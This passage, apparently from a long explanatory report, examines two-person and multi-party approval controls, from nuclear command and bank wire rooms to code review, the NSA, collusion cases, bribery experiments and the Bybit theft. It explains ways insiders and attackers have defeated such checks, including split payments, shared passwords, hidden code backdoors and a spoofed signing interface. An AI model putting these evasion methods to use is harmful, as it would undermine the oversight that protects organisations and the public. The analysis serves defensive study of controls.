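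His commander, Captain William Bassett, was suspicious because the alert level was one step below the level at which he expected a launch, and most of his crew's targets were not in the Soviet Union. He stalled and asked for confirmation. When a lieutenant at another site prepared to launch anyway, Bassett reportedly sent two armed men to shoot him if he tried. The command center then canceled the order.

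This would be a better example than B-59 if it were true. The missiles could not launch without the crew, and Bassett would have refused an order that passed every formal test because it did not fit what else he knew. But the lieutenant, who had the same training and codes, was ready to obey.

Other veterans of the Okinawa missile units told *Stars and Stripes* later that year that the event never happened and that Bordne's description did not fit the procedures they had worked under. Bassett had died by then and could not answer. In Bordne's account, several crews received the order and armed men went to threaten an officer, so many people should remember that night, yet no public document confirms it. Bordne may be sincere, but his account is too poorly supported to count as a success for multi-party authorization.

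### Petrov judged a warning

Stanislav Petrov, who often appears in lists of people who prevented nuclear war, was not an approver. On September 26, 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet center that used satellites to watch for American missile launches. The system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors the warning was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

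Meduza quotes Radchenko as saying the evidence for this episode is also a little unreliable. Even if Petrov's account is accurate, he was one judge in a reporting chain, with no authority to launch and no veto over anyone who did. If he had reported an attack, senior officers and political leaders would still have had to decide what to do, and some of them might have doubted it too.

His position gave him influence that a later approver would have lacked, because he could stop a false report before it reached his superiors.

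### Pristina airfield

A real veto occurred at the end of the Kosovo war in June 1999. About 200 Russian troops reached Pristina airfield before NATO's peacekeepers did. General Wesley Clark, the American who commanded NATO forces in Europe, wanted to block the runways to stop Russia from flying in reinforcements. General Mike Jackson, the British commander of the peacekeeping force, refused, telling Clark he would not start World War Three for him.

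NATO members lend their troops to the alliance but keep the right to refuse a particular task. Jackson called the chief of the defence staff in London, who supported him, and Britain would not let Clark use its soldiers to block the runways. So Clark did need someone else's consent, at least for British troops. Both generals later described the confrontation in their memoirs, so the evidence is far better than for B-59.

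It is much harder to show that the refusal averted a catastrophe. The Russian force was small, and neighboring countries had closed their airspace to Russian transport planes. Clark thought NATO could manage the risk. Blocking the runways might have led to shooting between Russian and NATO soldiers, or only to a few tense days.

Jackson could hold out partly because he had a superior whom Clark did not command. A subordinate who can appeal only through the person giving the order is in a much weaker position. His refusal also gained time, and diplomats later negotiated a role for the Russian troops.

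### What near misses can show

Four famous stories are not enough to estimate how often a second person refuses. Suppose that, on three occasions, an order would have led to disaster if one more person had consented. If such people refuse 90% of the time, the chance that all three refused is about 73%. If they refuse half the time, it is 12.5%. Three refusals would therefore favor the higher rate by about six to one, but only if someone had counted every such occasion, including any on which the second person agreed.

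Nobody has counted how often a required second person stops a catastrophe. Writers who look for averted disasters will find only refusals, whether the second person refuses 50% or 90% of the time, because the cases in which that person agreed are listed as disasters. Secrecy hides other cases. The National Security Archive says that the submarine commanders tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost 40 years, and a refusal that nobody boasts about may leave no trace. People who retell these events also favor a lone hero over a stuck signalman, as the popular version of B-59 shows.

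Near misses are better evidence of how a refusal can work than of how often approvers catch bad requests. One well-documented case can show that a senior officer will sometimes refuse a commander in a crisis, as Jackson did. A disputed case can still reveal a weakness worth checking, such as a launch crew that treats a matching code as sufficient reason to fire. To estimate the catch rate, researchers need places where people approve or reject many requests and someone records both the errors they catch and the ones they miss. Banks and software companies come closer to providing that than nuclear forces do.

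## How do banks and software teams divide control?

Banks and software companies divide important actions, such as payments and code changes, among people who enter, approve and check them. They do this every working day, so their approvers see far more requests than a missile crew does. An approver's chance of spotting a bad request depends heavily on how much of its effect they can see.

### A large payment, from request to reconciliation

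Suppose a manufacturer asks its American bank to wire $4 million to a new supplier. The bank will probably use Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. Fedwire is one of two systems that settle dollar wires, according to examination guidance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (2024). A Fedwire payment is final once the receiving bank has the money, so the sender can't cancel it after discovering a mistake.

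The bank first confirms that the request came from the customer. The FDIC lists callback requirements among the controls on wire transfers. In a callback, an employee calls the customer on a number the bank already has, to expose an outsider who has forged the request or taken over the customer's email.

A wire room employee then types in the payment. According to *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)*, an older guide for bank examiners, the payment next goes to a second terminal, where an independent employee checks that it is accurate and properly authorized. The bank should send it to the Federal Reserve only after this check. The check is meant to expose a clerk who invents a payment or redirects a genuine one, and it also catches typing errors. The approver has to compare the screen with the customer's original request, because someone who reads only the clerk's entry might notice an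 odd payee but would miss a changed account number.

After the payment has been sent, a third employee reconciles the accounts by comparing the bank's list of wires with the Federal Reserve's record of money leaving the bank and tracing any difference. Colluding bank staff have tried to hide payments, but the clerk and the approver can't edit the Federal Reserve's record, so reconciliation may reveal a payment they have hidden together, though too late to stop it.

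### Limits, vaults and compulsory leave

Banks also limit the amount that each employee can enter or approve. The NCUA's *Wire Transfer Review Procedures* tells examiners of US credit unions to review the limits set for the system and for each user, along with dual-control verification. A limit restricts the damage from one dishonest employee or stolen password and sends larger payments to someone more senior.

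An insider can get around a $500,000 limit by splitting $4 million into nine smaller payments. A daily cap on each user's total makes this harder. The wire room guide also calls for banks to keep lists of each day's wires, sorted by amount, account holder and sequence number. A cluster of payments just below the limit would stand out in the list sorted by amount, and a gap in the sequence numbers could reveal a deleted record.

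Banks keep cash and valuables under joint custody, which applies the two-person rule to opening a vault and handling its contents, often with two keys or a divided combination. When a customer leaves valuables with the bank, two employees should also list them together. Otherwise, a lone employee could pocket a bond and claim that the customer never deposited it, and the bank would have no other record to expose the theft.

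Compulsory leave is meant to expose frauds that need constant attention. A clerk who has stolen from one customer may have to cover the gap with another customer's money before the next statement goes out. A trader hiding a loss may have to keep replacing one fictitious trade with another. While the clerk or trader is away, a colleague will answer the calls and open the mail, and may find a transaction that makes no sense.

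The Federal Reserve expects banks to require employees in sensitive positions, especially trading and wire transfers, to be absent for at least two consecutive weeks. The absence should be long enough for all pending transactions to clear, and someone independent should monitor the transactions the employee normally handles. Letting the employee log in remotely during the absence would defeat its purpose. Banks may rotate people into different jobs instead.

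Compulsory leave offers little protection against a manipulated insider who makes one payment in good faith, because that person has nothing to hide. The callback is much more useful because it can contradict what the deceiver told the employee.

All of these controls depend on people carrying them out properly. The OCC's *Internal Control*, a handbook from the regulator of US national banks, warns that even well-trained and well-meaning staff can become "distracted, careless, tired, or confused".

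### Barings let one man check his own trades

Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader at its Singapore subsidiary, lost £827 million on Singaporean and Japanese exchanges. The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) set out the official findings. Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, summarized them in a statement to Parliament, recorded in Hansard (1995).

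Banks normally separate traders from the "back office", which confirms each trade with the other side, arranges payment and records the result. If a trader reports a profit on a trade that lost money, the back office should find that the exchange's records don't match. Leeson was head trader in Singapore and also ran the back office, so he controlled the paperwork that would have shown his losses.

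Nick Leeson began hiding losses at Barings almost as soon as he took the job in 1992. His cumulative losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, and most of the rest came in the first few weeks of 1995. Barings' internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that he stop running the back office, but the bank did not act on the recommendation. The subsidiary's outside auditor judged its controls satisfactory that year.

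Other people at Barings could have stopped Leeson. He needed cash to cover his losses, and most of it came from London, where staff sent the money without independently checking his requests or matching them to known trades. Clarke said that if managers had examined the supporting information, they should have found that it was meaningless. Managers generally believed Barings was lending the money to clients, but they did not ask why it was lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million as collateral.

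They also failed to question his profits. Leeson was supposedly doing arbitrage, exploiting small price differences between markets, which Barings regarded as risk-free. The inquiry concluded that such high profits from arbitrage should have looked abnormal. His apparent success may have made him harder to challenge. Throughout 1994, nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for supervising him.

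The inquiry found that Leeson could not have built up such a large position if Barings had had effective controls. This is a judgment about what would have happened, but the evidence for it is strong. The losses grew for more than two years, and London had some information about the account he used to hide them. Investigators could not establish his motives or whether he acted alone. Leeson declined to cooperate, and legal obstacles kept some documents in Singapore. His lawyers said the conclusions were inaccurate in various respects but gave no details.

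Separating the jobs in Singapore would have let someone other than Leeson notice the false records. That might still not have been enough, because the staff who released money in London were separate from him and approved his requests anyway.

### A software change, from review to release

Software teams divide control over the code that runs their products. Suppose an engineer at a payments company wants to change how its app checks passwords. She edits a copy of the code and submits the change as a "pull request", which shows the lines she has added and removed. Automated tests run on the new version. A colleague also reads the change, asks questions and either approves it or requests corrections.

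Her change then joins the main branch, the version from which the company builds its product. Many teams make this a protected branch, so the hosting service blocks any change that hasn't met certain conditions. On GitHub, a widely used service, a team can require passing tests and a set number of approvals, and authors can't approve their own pull requests.

If a code approval stays valid after the programmer adds more lines, she can get harmless code approved and then insert something else. A reviewer could also add code to a colleague's pull request and then approve it, so that nobody else has read the added lines. GitHub has settings to prevent both tricks, but a team has to turn them on. Administrators can often bypass the rules unless the team has removed that exception, and anyone who can edit the rules can switch them off.

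After approval, a separate build system turns the code into a working program, because engineers who built it on their own laptops could add something after the review. The company then releases the new version to a small share of users and watches for errors before giving it to everyone. Like a limit on payments, this reduces the damage from a mistake. It does much less against a backdoor (a hidden way into the system) that causes no errors until someone uses it.

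Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry standard that began at Google, defines levels for these practices that a software producer can claim to meet. At the highest level for source code in version 1.2, published in 2025, two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch. The author can be one of them, so "two-party review" often means a single independent reviewer. A change from an outsider needs two trusted reviewers. Separate levels for the build require a record of how the program was made, and the higher ones also require protecting that record from tampering.

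Google applies similar rules to its production systems, the machines that run its services. According to its published description, Binary Authorization for Borg can automatically check, before a program starts, whether its code was reviewed and came from a trusted build system. This check doesn't cover the actions engineers sometimes need to take directly on a running system, such as repairing a database.

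Google uses multi-party authorization for sensitive actions of that kind. In *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, most of them Google engineers, explain that requiring a second person's approval helps to prevent mistakes and deters insiders from abusing their access. They also warn that all the approvers in a large company may use the same centrally managed type of computer, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into others, and could then make a request and approve it.

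Google responded by requiring confirmation from a separate, more secure device, such as a specially protected phone. The engineer who made the request can confirm it, so this protects against a hacked computer but not against a dishonest engineer. Protecting against both requires a second person and a second kind of device. Google also provides an emergency override, called "breakglass", which logs engineers' actions for later review.

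### The NSA's two-person rule for administrators

System administrators can often read or copy whatever is on the machines they maintain, without changing any code that a colleague would review. Edward Snowden had this kind of access as a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. The Department of Defense Inspector General estimated that he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. He gave some of the material to journalists.

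In June 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told a congressional committee that the agency was considering a two-person requirement for access to highly sensitive data. Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* reports that the two people would have comparable authority and experience.

The following month Ashton Carter, the deputy defense secretary, announced the rule at a security conference in Aspen. According to Fox News' *US defense official NSA implements two-man rule to stop Snowden-style leaks*, administrators would have to work with a colleague when accessing sensitive, compartmented intelligence. Alexander said that the NSA had locked its server rooms and now required people to enter in pairs. But CBS News reported that he also warned that the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix, including some small ones with only one administrator.

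In *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2013) called two-person control effective but expensive, and easy for the NSA to implement while it worked out what else it needed to do. He noted that the Navy introduced two-person control of encryption keys after one of its officers, John Walker, sold keys to the Soviet Union.

By June 2015, the NSA had told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 security measures it began after the leaks. The inspector general examined seven of these and reported in August 2016 that the NSA had effectively implemented two, partly implemented two and failed to implement three effectively. One of the partly implemented measures was two-person access to data centers and machine rooms. Auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. An unlocked rack makes it easier for one of the two people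 in the room to reach a machine while the other is looking elsewhere.

The NSA had no guidance on managing the keys, either. It also could not document how many people had held privileged access before the leaks, because officials had tracked them in a manually kept spreadsheet that they no longer had. The agency accepted the recommendations but called its progress "a good news story", saying it had done a lot in a short time.

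Almost nine years after Carter's announcement, the NSA Office of the Inspector General's report for the six months to March 2022 still listed two-person access controls for data centers and equipment rooms as not properly implemented.

The public findings on two-person access concern entry to rooms, and the government has redacted much of the 2016 audit, so it is unclear how often an administrator working from a terminal elsewhere needs a colleague's agreement. The audit also found that the NSA had not fully implemented technology to monitor its privileged users, so much of their work may have gone unobserved even where entry to the room was controlled.

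### What an approver can verify

A payment has a payee, an account number and an amount, and a bank employee can check each against another record. The stated reason for the payment may still be false, as when a forged invoice persuades a customer to pay a criminal. But the approver knows that approving it will send, for example, $4 million to a particular account.

A code reviewer may read every line of a change and still not know what it does. In November 2003 an intruder added two lines to a copy of the source code for the Linux operating system, a trick Ed Felten explains in *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013). The lines looked like a routine check for invalid options and seemed to test whether the user's identity number was 0, the administrator's number. That test needs two equals signs in the C programming language. The intruder typed one, which set the number to 0 and would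 have given an ordinary user full control of the machine.

The intruder had bypassed the normal approval process, so the change was never reviewed. Even if it had been, a tired reviewer could easily have overlooked the missing character. Developers noticed the change because the altered copy did not match the main one and there was no record of approval. This kind of reconciliation might also catch an unauthorized payment.

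Other methods hide even more from reviewers. Boucher and Anderson showed in *Trojan Source* (2021) that invisible characters can make code appear on screen in a different order from the one the computer follows. Part of the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, was hidden in test files that a reviewer would have had little reason to open.

Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities (*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, 2013). On average the developers found about a third of the vulnerabilities, nobody found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily better. The result is only a rough guide to everyday review. These developers knew they were looking for security problems, which a reviewer on an ordinary day may not be, but they had to search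 a whole application instead of a few changed lines.

### More code for each reviewer

Before AI tools became common, much code review worked because changes were so small that a colleague could read them closely and ask the author why each line was there. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues studied nine million changes at Google for *Modern Code Review* (2018). The median change was 24 lines, most had only one reviewer, and developers spent about three hours a week reviewing.

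AI tools can write code much faster than people can read it. In 2025 Faros AI analyzed data from more than 10,000 developers and found that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but their review times were 91% longer. This is a correlation, and teams that adopt AI early may differ in other ways. Faros also has a commercial interest in the topic because it sells software for measuring engineering work.

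Anthropic reported in March 2026 that its code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. If review hours had stayed the same, each line would have received a third as much review time. The share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced an AI reviewer. Anthropic was announcing the reviewer as a product, so it had a reason to stress the problem. Still, the low starting figure suggests that many changes had been getting only a quick look, although some may have needed no comment.

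Volunteer projects have less capacity for the extra work. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, ended the project's rewards for reporting security flaws after a flood of poor submissions, many of them written by AI. These were reports rather than code, but someone on a small team still had to read each one to check whether the flaw was real.

Anthropic's AI reviewer comments on changes and leaves approval to a person. With three times as much code to review, that person may read the comments more carefully than the code. If the same model wrote and reviewed the change, a misunderstanding about what the code should do could affect both the code and the review, and the approver would see a review that flagged no problems.

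## How have insiders defeated the rule together?

An approver may understand a request and still let it through because he is part of the scheme. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about people who defraud their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases, 49% of which involved two or more people. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone, $125,000 when two people worked together (18% of cases), and $324,000 when three or more did (31%).

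The survey covers only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud, so it leaves out employees who are still covering for each other successfully. But ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, which probably raises the share of cases involving collusion, because bigger frauds tend to involve more people. The survey also doesn't count colleagues who refused to join a fraud, so it can't show how often a second approver turns out to be an accomplice.

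ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls together. Large frauds may also need more people. Only 48% of the accomplices were other employees, while 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. A vendor who pads an invoice makes a fraud easier but can't give the second approval. More than half of all the frauds happened because controls were missing or someone overrode them, so many of the thieves may have had no second approver to recruit.

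### Punjab National Bank

Indian prosecutors allege that between 2011 and 2017 officials at one Mumbai branch of the state-run Punjab National Bank (PNB) issued 1,214 fraudulent guarantees worth about $3.73 billion for the jeweler Nirav Modi's businesses. The Special CBI Court, Greater Mumbai's *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (2025), a ruling on whether one of the bank's executives should stand trial, sets out the case against them. PNB said in 2018 that Modi and his uncle, Mehul Choksi, had defrauded it of about $2.2 billion, according to Roy's *Top executives at fraud-hit PNB misled RBI, CBI alleges* (Reuters).

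Each guarantee was a "letter of undertaking", in which PNB promised to repay a loan if its customer did not. The branch sent the letters over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use, and overseas branches of other Indian banks then lent the money. The branch should have had an approved credit limit for the customer or taken a cash deposit for the full amount. It should also have entered each letter in PNB's core accounting system. That system wasn't connected to SWIFT, so staff could send a letter without recording it in the bank's accounts.

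Separate people were supposed to write, check and authorize each SWIFT message. The Hindu's *Choksi firms caused over ₹130-cr. loss in 2017* describes ten letters, issued on a single day, for which a junior official, Manoj Kharat, was both "maker and verifier" and the deputy manager, Gokulnath Shetty, was the authorizer, so two people would have filled three roles. Astro Awani's *Eyes wide shut* reports that passwords let Shetty, and sometimes a more junior official, both send and approve messages, so at other times one person may have been enough. Oman Observer's *Officials illegally accessed Level-5 SWIFT password, shared with firm* (2018) reports that Shetty told investigators he had obtained a high-level password without permission and shared it with others, including directors of Modi's companies. A customer with that password could in principle have approved its own guarantee.

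If the allegations are right, this was collusion made easier by shared credentials. The News Minute's *PNB scam* reports that investigators also accused Shetty of taking a 10.8-million-rupee bribe from a firm that arranged guarantees for one of Choksi's companies. But once colleagues share passwords, a record of two approvals no longer proves that two people approved, so it is harder to tell an accomplice from someone careless with a login. A senior PNB executive told Astro Awani that sharing passwords wasn't best practice but happened in the everyday rush of Indian banks.

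Neglect let the scheme continue. In August 2016 India's central bank warned banks about a similar fraud elsewhere and advised them to consider connecting SWIFT to their accounting systems and requiring a third authorization for large transactions. PNB's technology department postponed the connection until a planned software upgrade, and the chief executive approved the delay. Later that year a general manager falsely told the central bank that messages went out only after staff had entered them in the accounts. The auditors assigned to the branch reported nothing wrong. The Special CBI Court, Greater Mumbai discharged one executive after finding no evidence that he had been dishonest.

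A third authorization might have added little at a branch where people shared passwords. Connecting the systems would probably have helped more, because it wouldn't have depended on another employee saying no. Shetty retired in 2017, and his successor exposed the scheme. According to PNB's complaint, when the jewelry firms asked for more letters the following January, the successor asked for the full cash deposit, and the firms replied that they had never needed one before.

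### Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, got around its controls largely on his own. In January 2008 the bank discovered that he had built up unauthorized bets of about €50 billion on European share indexes, more than the bank's market value. It sold them in a falling market and announced a loss of €4.9 billion.

Kerviel was supposed to make pairs of trades whose risks roughly canceled out. He made one half for real and entered a fictitious trade for the other, so the bank's systems showed little overall risk. He had worked in the department that processed trades and knew when the checks took place. He could cancel a fictitious trade before anyone tried to confirm it with the other side, then enter a new one. When colleagues asked questions, he sometimes produced forged emails. The bank's first public account said he had also used other people's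 access codes.

Barings let Nick Leeson run the office that checked his trades, but Société Générale had separate staff to check Jérôme Kerviel's. The bank's internal investigators later counted about 75 alerts, including questions from the derivatives exchange Eurex in November 2007. Control staff generally followed their procedures, but they often accepted Kerviel's explanations without checking them against another source. His manager left in January 2007, and the bank took more than two months to replace him. Kerviel told police that he took only four days off that year and that this alone should have alerted his superiors.

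The main failure was neglect, perhaps with some misuse of other people's credentials. Investigators suspected an assistant who entered trades for Kerviel, but judges dropped the case. Kerviel has always maintained that his managers knew what he was doing and tolerated it while he made money. French courts rejected this and convicted him in 2010 of breach of trust, forgery and entering false data. But in 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because of the bank's failings.

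### The Malmstrom exams

Colleagues can also agree to break rules without stealing anything. In January 2014 the US Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been texting each other the answers to a monthly proficiency exam. Investigators found out by chance while looking into illegal drugs. By the end of the month the Air Force had suspended 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch force, on suspicion of cheating or failing to report it.

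The pass mark was 90%, and most of these officers could probably have passed honestly. But commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote, so officers felt they needed 100%. The Air Force later removed nine commanders and made the exam pass/fail.

These officers sit in pairs in the launch capsules and are meant to report each other's violations. A two-person rule relies on people objecting when they see a colleague break a rule, but at Malmstrom many apparently saw the cheating for months and kept quiet. Reporting it would have damaged the careers of friends they worked with every week. Nothing suggests that they would have helped each other launch a missile, which would have been far more serious and would still have required codes they didn't have.

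### A second official in a bribery game

None of these cases can show how the same people would have behaved alone, but experiments can compare people acting alone with people acting together. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) tested the two-person rule, often called the four-eyes principle in Europe, on 192 participants at the University of Munich.

In the basic version, a "briber" could send an official up to 12 units of money, and the experimenter tripled the amount. The official could reject the bribe, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return the favor. Returning the favor cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and took 24 from "the public", which was either other participants or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The instructions never mentioned corruption. Participants stayed in the same groups for ten rounds.

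In other groups, two officials decided together. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute, after which a single "no" blocked the deal. Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official and 47% with two, or 42% when the two had to split the bribe. If the two officials had decided independently, the veto could only have reduced corruption.

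The discussions help explain this. When two officials first disagreed about returning the favor, they ended up returning it 73% of the time if each received a full bribe and 53% of the time if they split one. Of the 132 statements Schikora classified from their messages, more than half were arguments for keeping a profitable relationship going or holding out for a larger bribe, and only 12% mentioned the harm to others.

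Pairs were not significantly more likely than individuals to accept a bribe, but they were more likely to deliver what the briber had paid for. A lone official more often kept the money and did nothing. Some of the officials who first voted "no" may also have been greedy rather than honest, so this doesn't quite mean that a corrupt official usually talks an honest one into taking bribes. The result was worse for the public either way, because a briber who can rely on getting the favor has more reason to pay.

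### What changes when approvers can talk

A later experiment gave the rule more support. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2018) put the second person on the briber's side, so that two people had to agree before offering a bribe. The rule had no effect when participants played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) noticed that the partners in this experiment couldn't talk to each other, while Schikora's could. Frank and colleagues had also let groups of three talk in a similar experiment in China and Germany, and the rule failed to reduce corruption there too. So Horten ran a game with 177 participants at the University of Passau in which two officials could accept a bribe only if both agreed. Only some pairs could chat beforehand, for 30 seconds.

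The share of bribes that both officials accepted rose from 25% without chatting to 41% with it. Individual officials were barely more willing to accept, taking 50% of bribes without chatting and 52% with it.

Two independent officials who each accept a bribe half the time will both accept a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), which is what Horten found without the chat. The chat made the officials more likely to reach the same answer. They agreed to reject more bribes, 38% compared with 25%, but this gave the public little extra protection because one rejection was already enough to stop a bribe. The public lost protection because there were fewer cases in which one official accepted and the other refused.

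This was a student project that paid people in snacks, and its statistical test treated every bribe as a separate observation even though the same people made several decisions. Its exact figures therefore deserve less weight than Schikora's. Bribers also offered fewer bribes when officials could talk, which offset some of the harm. Communication is still a plausible reason for the conflicting results, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including whether the second person was on the briber's or the official's side.

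### Lying in pairs

In Weisel and Shalvi's *Corrupt Collaboration*, two people could make money by telling matching lies. Player A rolled a die in private and reported a number. Player B saw that number, rolled another die in private and reported a number. They earned money only if the two reports matched, and higher numbers paid more. A double four paid each player €4, and a double six paid each €6. Each pair did this 20 times.

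Honest players would report a double about 16.7% of the time. The 20 pairs in the main version, all students in Germany, reported doubles 81.5% of the time, and 36 other people who rolled and reported both dice alone reported them 54.9% of the time. Half of the B players reported a double in all 20 rounds, including all five whose partners reported a six every time and five of the other 15. B players seem to have taken a partner's obvious lie as an invitation to lie too.

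Player B resembles an approver who gets a bonus only when the deal goes through. When the experimenters paid B a flat €1 but still paid A for doubles, the share of doubles fell to about 41%. That is still more than twice the honest rate, so some people will lie for a partner even when they gain nothing themselves. But the drop is a good reason to pay approvers the same whether they approve or refuse.

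Weisel and Shalvi found much the same pattern with 236 people in the United Kingdom, where doubling the payoffs made no difference. Adding £2 to every payment, so that people earned something even without a double, seemed to reduce lying, but the evidence for this was weaker.

Sharing the blame may make a dishonest act easier. In Behnk, Hao and Reuben's *Partners in Crime* (2017), people were willing to behave more antisocially when they acted in pairs. Verbel's *Easier Together* (2024) found that people were more willing to take part in bribery, which needs a partner, than to embezzle alone, even though the outcomes were equivalent. A colleague can also discourage dishonesty. In the embezzlement experiment in *Deterrence, peer effect, and legitimacy in anti-corruption policy-making*, people stole less when they had just watched another official act honestly.

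### From the laboratory to the office

Most people in these games were students playing for small sums, with no job or reputation to lose. *Collaborative dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combines 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people and reports that they lied together more in laboratories than in field studies, and more when nobody else suffered for it. Both findings suggest that the games exaggerate how readily colleagues would cheat at work. But people also lied more when they stood to gain more, and a real bribe can be worth far more than a few euros. Groups took an average of 35.6% of the extra profit that lying could have earned them, according to a summary in Scientific American, so Weisel and Shalvi's pairs were not typical.

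The games also leave out the risk of asking a colleague to join in. Schikora's officials could safely suggest a corrupt deal because nobody could report them. In an office, the risk of being reported probably deters many people who would have gone along in the laboratory. But real colleagues, unlike strangers at a computer, have years to learn whom they can trust. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how two people reach agreement once someone has suggested a corrupt deal than of how often anyone suggests one.

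### The price of an inspector's silence

A 1986 model of collusion by the economist Jean Tirole helps show when an inspector will report what he finds. In the model, an owner employs a worker and hires an inspector to watch him. The inspector sometimes finds evidence that the worker wants kept from the owner. The inspector can hide evidence but can't invent it.

Applied to fraud, suppose the organization pays the inspector a reward R for reporting and the thief offers him a bribe B for keeping quiet. If he cares only about money, he reports when

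R > B.

The thief will pay no more than he gains from the inspector's silence, including the money he keeps and the punishment he avoids. A reward larger than that gain therefore beats any bribe he would offer. If the gain is $100,000, the organization needs to offer slightly more than $100,000.

In practice a bribe is worth less to the inspector than it costs the thief, because the inspector has to hide the money and may go to prison for taking it. If he values each dollar of a bribe at a fraction v, he reports when R > vG. With v at 0.6, a reward just above $60,000 would be enough. But reporting has a cost as well, such as losing friends or being pushed out of a job. If that cost is C, the condition becomes

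R > vG + C.

With C at $50,000, the reward has to exceed $110,000, which is more than the thief stood to gain. Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation can therefore be as effective as a larger reward, and may cost less.

If a second inspector can also report the theft and collect the reward, the thief has to pay both inspectors to stay silent. Leaving aside the cost of reporting, each reward then needs to exceed only vG/2, or $30,000 in this example. This assumes that the two inspectors decide separately and that neither is already part of the scheme. The organization can also reduce G. For example, if a bank lowers the amount that any one approval can release, the thief has less to share with an accomplice.

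Real whistleblower rewards are often a percentage of what the authorities collect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% when sanctions exceed $1 million. If the authorities recovered only what the thief gained, a 30% reward would be worth 0.3G, half of the 0.6G needed in the example before counting the cost of reporting. If they collected three times the gain, the reward would be worth 0.9G. Collecting anything may be difficult, since 56% of the organizations in ACFE's survey recovered nothing.

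Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in that survey, and more than half of the tips came from employees. In the six regions outside North America and Western Europe, only 8% to 19% of the victim organizations offered rewards to whistleblowers, so most employees who reported fraud there did so without being promised money. This doesn't show that rewards would have produced more tips.

Large rewards can also cause problems. An inspector who can fabricate evidence, which Tirole's model rules out, might accuse an innocent colleague. An inspector whose reward depends on the size of the fraud might wait for it to grow before reporting it. And a reward can't influence an approver who has taken no bribe and sincerely believes that the act is right or the request is genuine, because that approver doesn't know there is anything to report.

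## How have several approvers been deceived at once?

An honest approver can approve a harmful act because he believes it is harmless, and the same lie may reach his fellow approvers. Sometimes several real approvers see the same false information, as when three executives of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit unknowingly approved a theft in February 2025. In other cases an attacker invents people, so that the only real approver thinks several others agree with him. A check that exposes one of these deceptions may not expose the other.

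### Bybit's signers saw a routine transfer

Bybit kept a large store of ether, a digital currency, in a "cold" wallet disconnected from the internet, and occasionally moved some of it to an online "hot" wallet. According to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, at least three signers had to approve each transfer out of the cold wallet.

On February 21, 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, logged on to approve an apparently routine transaction (The New York Times, *A US$1.5bil hack*, 2025). Two other executives also approved it. The addresses and amounts on their screens matched what they expected, according to Márquez's *A Group of North Korean Hackers Pulled Off the Biggest Crypto Robbery*. The timing didn't look odd either, because Bybit had scheduled a transfer between two of its wallets (Bybit, 2025). But the request they signed gave thieves control of the company's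 cold wallet. About half an hour later, Bybit's chief financial officer phoned Zhou to say the ether was gone.

The thieves took more than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth about $1.5 billion. This was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes it to North Korea.

All three signers relied on the same outside web service, Safe{Wallet}, to see what they were approving. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the thieves broke into the computer of one of the service's developers and changed what the web page displayed. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), published on the day of the theft, had instead suggested that the attackers compromised several signers' devices. The later explanation is more worrying for quorums, because the attackers needed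 to corrupt only the one service that all the signers trusted. A fourth or fifth signer looking at the same page would probably have approved too.

Asking each other would not have exposed the fraud, but the signers had another source of information. Zhou signed with a separate device that holds his cryptographic key and has its own small screen. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, a company that helped trace the money, told Communications of the ACM that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the hardware device, though these devices often display complex transactions as strings of characters that few executives could interpret. Bybit also had an AI system that checked for suspicious withdrawals, but it probably didn't monitor the web page, and such a system can classify a transfer as normal when the right people have approved it.

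Bybit had some warning that the arrangement was weak. Three or four months earlier, its staff had noticed that Safe{Wallet} did not work well with the company's own security systems. Zhou later said that Bybit should have stopped using it.

### Drift's council signed in advance

Trail of Bits placed the Bybit theft in a series with two from 2024, which took $230 million from the exchange WazirX and $50 million from Radiant Capital. The closest case in 2026 is the April 1 theft of about $285 million from Drift, a platform for trading cryptocurrency derivatives.

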